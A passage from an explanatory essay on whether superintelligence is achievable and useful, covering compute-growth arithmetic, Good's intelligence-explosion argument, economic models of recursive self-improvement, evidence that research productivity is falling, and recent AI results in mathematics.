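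Some advantages may also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues report Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact ideas because they think much faster than they can communicate. Machines that exchange data in bulk may have less need for such ideas, and may never form them.

Still, the conclusion could hold even if individual systems became no more intelligent. By Genewein and colleagues' definition, an ASI must outperform large organisations of experts, and numbers and speed matter a lot in that comparison. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. It is less clear how well such a workforce could be organised. Groups of AI agents today benefit mostly from working in parallel, and it is unknown how much near-identical copies could gain from specialising.

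No amount of hardware would make a machine all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any intelligence: signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, experiments and construction take time, measurements are imprecise, and no method can solve some mathematical problems. But people face the same limits, so we can infer little from them about how far a machine could surpass people. Perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer could handle, yet chess programs beat every human by using good approximations. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

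### Google DeepMind's arithmetic

Premise 3, the growth of computing power, is the easiest to put into numbers. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, from three trends:

- Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power every year.
- Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
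- Better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the computing each year, which has the effect of tripling the hardware.

Together, these factors multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, rounded down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive.

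Spending cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for ten years, because it would multiply by about 9,500. At that rate, Meta's capital budget of $145 billion for 2026 would grow to nearly $1,400 trillion a year, more than ten times what the world produces annually. Even three years of such growth would take Meta's budget past $2 trillion.

Genewein and colleagues allow for this doubt with a second calculation that leaves out spending. They multiply the yearly gains from hardware (1.5 times) and algorithms (3 times) to get 4.5, which they round down to 4. At that rate, the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by three quarters every year.

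| Years from now | Cost divided by | Work that costs $1 billion today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4⁶ = 4,096 | about $244,000 |
| 8 | 4⁸ = 65,536 | about $15,300 |
| 10 | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 | about $954 |

This calculation assumes that both trends continue for a decade, although the tripling in the efficiency of running models was measured on openly available models over a much shorter period. It also assumes that the work stays the same, so it shows only how the cost of today's abilities would fall, not whether new ones would emerge. It covers the cost of computing rather than the price customers pay. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, but some of that drop came from competition between sellers.

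Small changes in the yearly rate greatly change the result. If costs only halved each year, the billion-dollar job would still cost about $977,000 after ten years. If only hardware improved, by 1.5 times a year, it would cost about $17 million. The fall to $954 therefore depends mostly on the assumption that researchers will keep finding better algorithms.

AI ability does not rise in proportion to computing power. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate which implies that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. To gain the same number of points each year, developers therefore have to multiply their effective compute by the same factor each year.

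### Good's argument for self-improving machines

The British statistician I. J. Good offered a reason why it might not slow. His 1965 argument has this structure:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
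4. Those machines could do the same in turn.
5. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but its failure does not refute his argument about what would happen once the machine existed.

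Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Weak forms already exist, since AI systems help design chips and write research code. Some developers publish measurements of how much of their own AI research they have automated.

Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, worked out a version based on speed in 1985. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips and need two years to double chip speed. Running on the faster chips, they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the doublings after that take six months, three months, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... add up to four years, so speed would become infinite within four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out. The speed-up would also be limited if a factory needed three months to make each new chip, however fast its designers think, because no generation could then take less than three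 months.

Good's step from premise 4 to the conclusion has a similar gap, because "better" could mean only slightly better. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the second designs one 5% more capable than itself, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing itself, as an example of repeated self-improvement that levelled off, though at a level above the best human players.

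The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that an intelligence explosion needs very fast growth over a long period, while in most fields each further improvement takes more work than the last. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, is a strong assumption. They expect physical and economic limits to slow growth eventually, making the curve S-shaped. They also cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

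One argument is that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many after about 15 months. If spending doesn't grow, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take almost two years. The additional researchers could do more thinking, but they would still need computers for their experiments and time to run them.

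An S-shaped curve could also flatten well above the human level. Thorstad's objection therefore tells more strongly against an explosion than against superintelligence.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists and AI researchers, reply directly to Good. They argue that even fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because ideas may get harder to find and other inputs may run short. They ask when progress would speed up by itself, without more human researchers or computing power.

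Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. Growth accelerates if this raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, stays steady if it raises it by exactly 1%, and gradually slows if it raises it by less. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, but in industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect alone has fallen well short of the 1% threshold. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI systems, which can help find the next improvement. Growth would accelerate only if this help more than made up the shortfall.

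They express the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the gain in capability at 6.5 points on the Epoch index. The product exceeds 1 only if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

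To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic had in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have made the engineers roughly ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They also think the effect of each point has been growing, so they do not rule out a change soon.

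The margin between the estimated 9% and the 15% threshold is thinner than it looks, because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research inputs triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs have probably also grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. The method is useful, but the data are too poor for a firm answer.

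Acceleration might also be brief or narrow. For example, two processes might each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI systems might be able to make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process came to need no computing, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would therefore jump and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the skills needed to improve algorithms from the broader skills that the rest of the economy needs. AI systems could rapidly get better at optimising code while improving much more slowly at medicine or management.

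*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a similar test, using a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. The number is a measure of the feedback's strength against the rate at which research gets harder, and improvements compound when it is above 1. In this model, the number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed AI development accelerating. Progress could also be fast while the number was below 1, for example because investment was rising, so fast progress is not by itself evidence that Good's loop has begun.

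### Other routes past the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence, including recursive self-improvement. Developers could follow several at once, and progress on one could help the others.

| Route | How it would work | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computing power | Money, energy or good data may run short, or the gains may shrink |
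| New methods | Algorithms that learn from less data or keep learning after release | Nobody can predict when researchers will find them |
| Groups of AI systems | Many human-level systems divide up work, as firms and markets do | Coordination may cost more as groups grow |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems | The process may fade out or lack reliable tests |

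Each doubt has a possible answer. Simulations and self-play could supply data, as they did for AlphaGo Zero, when human text runs out, and income from AI services could pay for more computers. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know whether the doubts or the answers will prove right. But they think AI is unlikely to level off close to human ability, at least if the combined ability of groups of systems counts, because the things that would stop it, such as a shortage of energy or chips, have no particular connection to how intelligent people are.

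Testing is a problem on every route beyond human ability. Once systems surpass experts, comparing them with people no longer shows which of two systems is better, and nobody yet has a practical test of general intelligence above the human level. Developers could keep improving their systems at tasks with clear answers without knowing whether the systems were improving at anything else.

They could also decide to stop. Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown as a possible obstacle. It could follow an accident, public opposition or regulation, but they warn that economic and military competition may override it.

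## Are scientific breakthroughs held back by the limits of human intelligence?

Altman and Hassabis have both suggested that people can't make some discoveries unaided. In a January 2025 blog post, quoted in *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*, Altman wrote that superintelligent tools could speed up discovery "well beyond what we are capable of doing on our own". He also wrote in the same post that "With superintelligence, we can do anything else", as quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s ambitious leap toward superintelligence*.

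When Hassabis introduced Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he founded in 2021, he described biology as an information-processing system that is probably "far too complex and messy" to reduce to a few neat equations. He wrote that mathematics turned out to be the right language for physics, and that AI may suit biology in the same way.

In its most ambitious form, the belief is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and that the diseases still uncured involve more interacting parts than anyone can hold in mind. On this view, scientists have responded by training for longer, specialising and forming bigger teams, yet each achieves less than their predecessors did. Some answers may even need concepts that a human brain cannot form. If so, more money and more scientists will not be enough without better minds.

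This reasoning conflates three claims: that ideas are getting harder to find, that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and that human understanding has a fixed limit. Each claim rests on different evidence and calls for a different remedy.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. These four economists split growth into two factors:

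growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the amount of progress per unit of research effort. Many theories of economic growth assume that it stays constant, which would mean a fixed number of researchers could keep living standards rising at a fixed rate forever. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption by dividing the yearly percentage improvement in a field, such as the growth in harvests per acre, by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as the number of researchers that total research spending, on equipment as well as salaries, could have hired at the average income of university-educated men.

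| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 19-fold |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down 4-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

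Progress in chips was measured by the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years throughout the period. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. The main alternative ways of choosing which companies' research counts as relevant give multiples from 8 to 26. Bloom and colleagues still put the increase at more than 18-fold when the American Economic Review published the paper in 2020.

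Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. The productivity figures for these crops count only research on seeds. When Bloom and colleagues also counted research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides, research productivity fell less, and for cotton it rose.

Research productivity fell across the economy as a whole. Growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, slowed by less than half from the 1930s to the 2000s, while research effort grew 23-fold. The economy-wide measure matters because research productivity could fall in every field without falling overall, if inventors kept opening up new technologies as old ones ran into diminishing returns, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors.

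Research productivity in the US economy halves about every 13 years on average. Suppose a country's million researchers produce 2% growth. Thirteen years later, the same number would produce only 1%, so the country would need two million to stay at 2%. It would need four million after 26 years and 16 million after 52.

If the country kept only its first million researchers, growth would slow, but it would not halve every 13 years. In a model that Bloom and colleagues find broadly consistent with their evidence, ideas get harder to find as discoveries accumulate, so slower discovery also slows the rise in difficulty. By their equation, growth would fall to about 1.2% after 13 years and 0.65% after 39.

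The same model explains why research productivity fell so fast in the chip industry, one of the most successful industries. Each 1% improvement in chips makes further growth only about 0.2% harder to achieve, compared with more than 3% in the economy as a whole, but companies did so much chip research that its productivity still fell quickly.

### Is constant percentage growth a fair standard?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, objects to how Bloom and colleagues measure progress. After 25 doublings, a chip has about 32 million times as many transistors as one from the early 1970s. The next doubling will add another 32 million times that original number, so the commentary argues that it is unsurprising that this takes more people than the first doubling did. If we count transistors added instead of percentage growth, an 18-fold increase in researchers brought a 32-million-fold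 increase in results, so each researcher now achieves nearly two million times as much.

Bloom and colleagues partly concede this point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Measuring percentage growth still makes sense for the question economists were asking, since living standards have grown by a fairly steady percentage. But much of their evidence shows that a steady number of scientists cannot sustain exponential growth, not that scientists are becoming less able to make discoveries.

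The objection has less force in medicine, where Bloom and colleagues did not expect exponential growth. They counted new drugs approved in the United States, and found that approvals per unit of research effort fell to about an eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth by 2014. For cancer, they estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and compared this with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

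But the cancer result depends on how effort is measured. When it is measured by all publications about cancer, not just trials, productivity fell only 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. It rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so research in a field can become easier for a time.

A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the science and technology blog Nintil, applied the method to China and Germany and found the same pattern. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews the paper alongside other evidence and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder.

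The cause of the decline is much less certain than the decline itself. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be spending more on defensive research, which protects their market position rather than improving their products. To the extent that this explains the decline, the limits of scientists' intelligence are not the cause, and stronger competition might help more than smarter researchers.

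### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) offers an explanation that does involve human limits. People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited speed, so as knowledge accumulates, each new generation must either study for longer or master a smaller part of it. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

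Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The patents named their inventors but did not give their ages, so he searched a public website of birth dates and found matches for about 56,000 people. He then looked at three trends:

- **Age at first invention** rose by 0.66 years per decade. To avoid counting older people who had already patented something before the records began, Jones included only inventors who first appeared after 1985, between the ages of 25 and 35.
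- **Team size** rose from an average of 1.73 inventors per patent to 2.33, an increase of 35%. It rose in all 36 categories of technology he examined.
- **Specialisation** increased too. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next.

Jones acknowledges that the inventors with known ages were not a random sample. Larger teams could also have other causes, such as cheaper communication or a greater willingness to share credit. But teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields where each new patent built on a longer chain of earlier ones, which supports his explanation.

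Age at first invention, however, was about the same in every field, regardless of how much there was to learn. Jones suggests that this is because people choose their careers, and fewer would enter a field that required far more years of study for the same income. Inventors in fields with more to learn therefore master a narrower part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

Jones's later paper, *Age and Great Invention* (2010), finds that innovators are productive over a shrinking part of their lives. This reduces their total output, especially if people have their greatest raw ability when young. But the later start cannot explain much of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured. Inventors start 0.66 years later each decade, so they lose less than three years of their careers over four decades, while research productivity in the US economy falls by about seven eighths. If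 the burden of knowledge explains a large part of that fall, it must do so mainly through narrower expertise and the drawbacks of working in teams.

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that researchers can miss a discovery when their expertise is narrow. One group of medical papers reported that fish oil made blood flow more easily. Another described poor blood flow in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that makes fingers and toes turn cold and numb. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and nobody seems to have proposed fish oil as a treatment until Swanson read both sets of papers. A small trial later found that it helped some patients. The discovery required wide reading, but the specialists could have understood every idea involved.

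### The dispute over disruptive research

Evidence that research costs more doesn't show whether scientists are making fewer breakthroughs. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure this more directly in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on the CD index, which runs from −1 to 1.

The index is based on the idea that a breakthrough makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite the breakthrough and stop citing what came before. To score a paper, Park and colleagues looked at later papers that cited it, its references, or both. Each later paper counts as +1 if it cites only the original, −1 if it cites both the original and its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score is the average. If three later papers cite only the original, five cite both and two cite only the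 references, the score is (3 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.2, which means the original mostly built on existing work.

Average disruptiveness scores for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and scores for patents also fell steeply from 1980. The number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly steady, but the average fell because researchers published far more work that was less disruptive. This is consistent with Bloom's finding that effort rises while results do not. Park and colleagues linked the decline partly to scientists drawing on narrower areas of existing knowledge, as Jones's account would predict.

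Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that errors in the data had produced most of the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once it is cited. They checked a sample of these papers and found that most did have references, which the database had missed. Such gaps are more common in older records.

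For example, suppose every correctly recorded paper scores 0.02, regardless of year. If 30% of the early papers have missing references, the average for that period is about 0.31. If the share later drops to 5%, the average falls to about 0.07. Disruptiveness appears to have dropped by more than three quarters, although the papers themselves have not changed.

Park and colleagues replied that a statistically significant decline remains even when they exclude papers and patents with no recorded references. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the size of the decline. Their dispute leaves little reason to trust the original figure of more than 90%. Citation patterns also can't show that the limits of human intelligence caused the decline. Another possible cause is that scientists may have become more cautious because of how universities hire and funders award grants.

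### Is there a ceiling on human understanding?

The claim that some truths are permanently beyond human understanding comes from philosophy, and Colin McGinn stated it precisely in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, and McGinn sees no reason to think the series ends with people.

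McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences by looking inward, but this tells us nothing about the brain. When we examine the brain, we find tissue and electrical signals but never an experience. McGinn argues that any concept we derive in either way will describe only experience or only the brain, not how they connect. He thinks the connection has a natural explanation that a different kind of mind might even find simple, but that human minds cannot grasp.

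The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar distinction between problems, which people can at least approach with methods they understand, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first raised. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction, because they have no concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks people are born with a capacity for forming scientific theories, which lets them develop rich explanations from limited evidence. A capacity that favours certain kinds of theory will also make others hard or impossible to find.

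The physicist David Deutsch rejects this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation:

1. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. A mind is a program running on a physical system.
3. A person with enough paper and time can carry out the steps of any program.
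4. So other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can use machines to increase both.

The weakest step is from carrying out a program to understanding what it does. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The answers may be perfect, but the person does not understand them. Deutsch could reply that people, unlike rats, also create new explanations, and that this ability sets them apart. McGinn would ask why an ability to create some explanations should extend to all of them.

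Deutsch's argument is also about what is possible in principle. A person who carried out one step every second, without sleeping, would complete about 1.6 billion steps in 50 years, and an ordinary laptop can do that many in about a second. An explanation might therefore be understandable to people in principle but far too long for anyone to work through. This would be a practical limit even if the kind of limit McGinn describes does not exist.

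No experiment has settled the matter, because an unsolved problem looks the same whether it is very hard or impossible for us. Past claims of impossibility have a poor record. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never know what stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify chemical elements from the light they give off, and astronomers could soon identify elements in stars. Comte's mistake does not refute McGinn, though, because it concerned what evidence people could obtain rather than what they could understand.

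### How people already exceed their individual limits

Science has long relied on more than individual brains. Writing lets people use more information than they can remember, and computers do calculations that nobody could finish by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Some mathematicians complained that the proof gave them no insight into why the theorem was true, but few now doubt that it is.

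Organisations also extend human ability. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra, and the original proof fills more than 10,000 journal pages. Genewein and colleagues observe that a modern research institution can tackle problems too hard for any single polymath. They add that division of labour gives scientists time to think. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to spend his days farming or hunting, even if he had every relevant book.

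These aids don't remove every limit. The papers needed to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome were in libraries, but someone still had to read them, and team members must explain their ideas to each other slowly, in words. And tools may increase our memory and speed without changing which concepts we can form. McGinn could accept every achievement above and still believe that consciousness will remain a mystery. But anyone who says a scientific problem exceeds human ability has to compare it with what people can do together, with all their instruments, rather than with what one person can hold in mind.

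### More researchers or more capable ones?

If research productivity is falling, science needs more research effort, which could come from large numbers of AI systems that are only as intelligent as people. Training more scientists takes years, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that a developer could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

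However, extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues rechecked their results on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers produces only about 1.7 times as many new ideas. In that case, getting 18 times as many ideas would take about 47 times as many researchers. Duplication could be worse among copies of a single AI model, which may tend to produce the same ideas. Laboratories would still have to wait for experiments and clinical trials.

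AI could relieve the burden of knowledge even more directly. Developers can copy a trained system, so nobody would have to teach each new researcher from the beginning. A single system could also learn many specialties and notice connections like those Swanson found. It would know more than any living scientist, but it would not have to be a superintelligence, because it would not need to reason better than a good specialist in any one field.

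Hassabis's point about biology is a good reason to use AI in the field, but a much weaker reason to build a general system that surpasses people at everything. If living things are too complicated for neat equations, biologists need models that can represent a great many interacting parts. Those models don't have to be superintelligent. AlphaFold, a narrow system, already does this for protein structures.

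Superhuman intelligence would be necessary only if some breakthroughs required ideas that humans cannot understand. AI developers do not usually promise to solve the standard examples of problems that may be beyond us, such as consciousness and free will. Nobody has shown that a cure for cancer or a better battery depends on a concept people cannot form. Practical limits are more plausible in these fields, though computers and specialised models already help people overcome many of them. More capable systems might still make the same discoveries faster or more cheaply, which would be a reason to want them even if people could eventually manage without them.

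Superintelligent systems might share this limit. If Lerchner is right about the abstraction barrier, models trained on human writing may be unable to invent fundamentally new concepts. If he is wrong and a machine finds an explanation that humans can't understand, people could still benefit from it, just as a drug can work when neither the patient nor the doctor understands why. That would be enough for a company that wants cures. It would be a less complete success for xAI, which says it wants to understand the universe, or for Hassabis, who says he has always wanted to understand the world, because only the machine would understand the explanation.

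## How much would more capable AI speed up discovery?

How much AI could speed up discovery depends on the field and on how much of the waiting AI could remove. In mathematics, nearly all the work is thinking. A team developing a drug also has to grow cells, recruit patients and wait to see whether they recover, and a more intelligent team would still have to wait.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

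Amodei built his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* around this question. Economists measure the marginal return to labour by asking, for example, how much more a farm would produce with one extra worker and the same land and tools. Amodei asks how much faster a task would get done if whoever was doing it became more intelligent and nothing else changed. He compares this to an air force, which needs both pilots and planes: hiring more pilots achieves little once the planes run out. He lists five things that can limit the value of extra intelligence:

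- **The speed of the outside world:** cells and animals grow at their own pace, and machines take time to build.
- **Missing data:** particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity:** nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People:** laws, clinical trial rules and habits all slow change, often for good reasons.
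- **Physical laws:** these set limits that no amount of thought can remove.

Amodei expects all but the last of these limits to loosen over time, because an intelligent system can look for ways around them. For example, it might design an experiment that can be done in a laboratory dish instead of in an animal.

Amodei estimates that powerful AI would speed up progress in biology about tenfold, compressing the next 50 to 100 years of advances into 5 to 10. He argues that much of this progress comes from a small number of broadly useful tools, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, and that the same few scientists often invent several of them. Many of these tools could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took about 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. He thinks this suggests that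 more talented researchers would find such tools much faster. He doubts that the gain could be a hundredfold, because discoveries build on one another, and experiments on animals and people take time.

Amodei thinks a tenfold speedup could be enough to eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. The factor of ten is an informed guess, based on the history of a few inventions rather than on a calculation. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious, warning that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing.

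### A ten-year drug programme

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The same formula applies to any project whose parts follow one another:

new time = old time × [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here p is the share of the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years. Four years are spent on work that AI can do, such as choosing a target in the body and designing a molecule to act on it. The other six are spent on laboratory tests and trials. If AI does its part ten times faster, the programme takes 10 × (0.6 + 0.04) = 6.4 years.

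| AI does its four years of work | Whole programme | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 8 years | 1.25 times |
| 10 times faster | 6.4 years | 1.56 times |
| 100 times faster | 6.04 years | 1.66 times |
| instantly | 6 years | 1.67 times |

Going from ten times faster to instant saves less than five months. To finish the whole programme in one year, AI would have to shorten the tests and trials as well.

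Amodei is estimating how many advances arrive each year, so his estimate doesn't require every programme to take a tenth of the time. A company could run ten programmes side by side if it could find the money, clinics and volunteers. AI could also pick better drugs. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so raising that to three in ten would triple the number of new drugs without shortening any trial.

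More effective drugs can also need smaller trials. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Amodei similarly blames slow trials partly on drugs that barely work. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how fast development can go. The company settled on the design within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Even with emergency funding and a very effective product, testing and manufacturing took nearly all of those eleven months.

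### Is intelligence the main constraint?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change than Amodei does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into products, persuading people to use them and reorganising work around them are separate steps, and a breakthrough in the first does not speed up the others equally. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took about 40 years.

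In a second essay from 2025, on whether AI could slow science, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of papers has grown much faster than knowledge. They compare AI tools to extra lanes on a road where the real delay is a tollbooth. If scientists already publish more than their colleagues can absorb, producing papers faster could add to the backlog. Tools that predict well could leave researchers content with a bad theory, as ancient astronomers were when they kept adding circles to an Earth-centred model. AI can also spread mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan have collected hundreds of papers whose machine-learning results were too optimistic because information about the answers had leaked into the training data.

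One reply is that AI could help with the bottlenecks too, by checking papers, repeating analyses and explaining results. Factories also took decades to adapt partly because people had to redesign them. If AI systems can do some of that work, past delays are a poor guide to future ones. This argument is strongest for tasks done on computers, and much weaker for delays caused by a hospital's procedures or a regulator's duty to be careful.

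Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, questioned the economic importance of research. They attributed only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to research and development. They also pointed out that scientists' jobs include handling equipment and managing people, so an AI system able to do all of a scientist's work could do most other jobs too. They expected AI to create most of its economic value by automating ordinary work, and both soon helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate such work. Their argument is compatible with a large acceleration in science, but it casts doubt on the idea that curing diseases and inventing materials would be the first large effect of AGI.

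Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, raised a different doubt in a March 2025 essay. Amodei had pictured "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wolf, who describes himself as a top student but a mediocre researcher, thought developers were more likely to get a country of obedient students. He argued that models learn to give the answers people expect, and that tests reward them for solving problems that already have solutions. He thought the great scientists asked questions nobody else had thought of or dared to ask.

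A mathematical result from 2026 partly answers Wolf's objection. In August, Claude failed at the problem an Anthropic employee had given it but solved a related one on its own initiative. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), took this as a sign that AI can do interesting research rather than just solve the problems people give it. But mathematicians had been working on the related problem for decades, so Claude chose an existing question rather than coming up with a new one.

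### OpenAI's results in mathematics

In 2025, OpenAI forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026. The results in mathematics went far beyond that. In May, the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results on long-standing problems. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

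The next claim, in September, concerned one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay smooth. OpenAI claimed that they do not. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that, when an outside force acts on the fluid, a solution can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write it in Lean and check it.

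Those 88 hours overstate how much AI sped up the discovery. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took on the problem after hearing that rivals were close to solving it. The rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. Buckmaster said that OpenAI reached its answer using the approach he and Alpöge had been following. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. The company reportedly spent millions of dollars and ran 10,000 agents. Many mathematicians consider the result credible, though it has not yet been formally recognized. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own, stronger solution.

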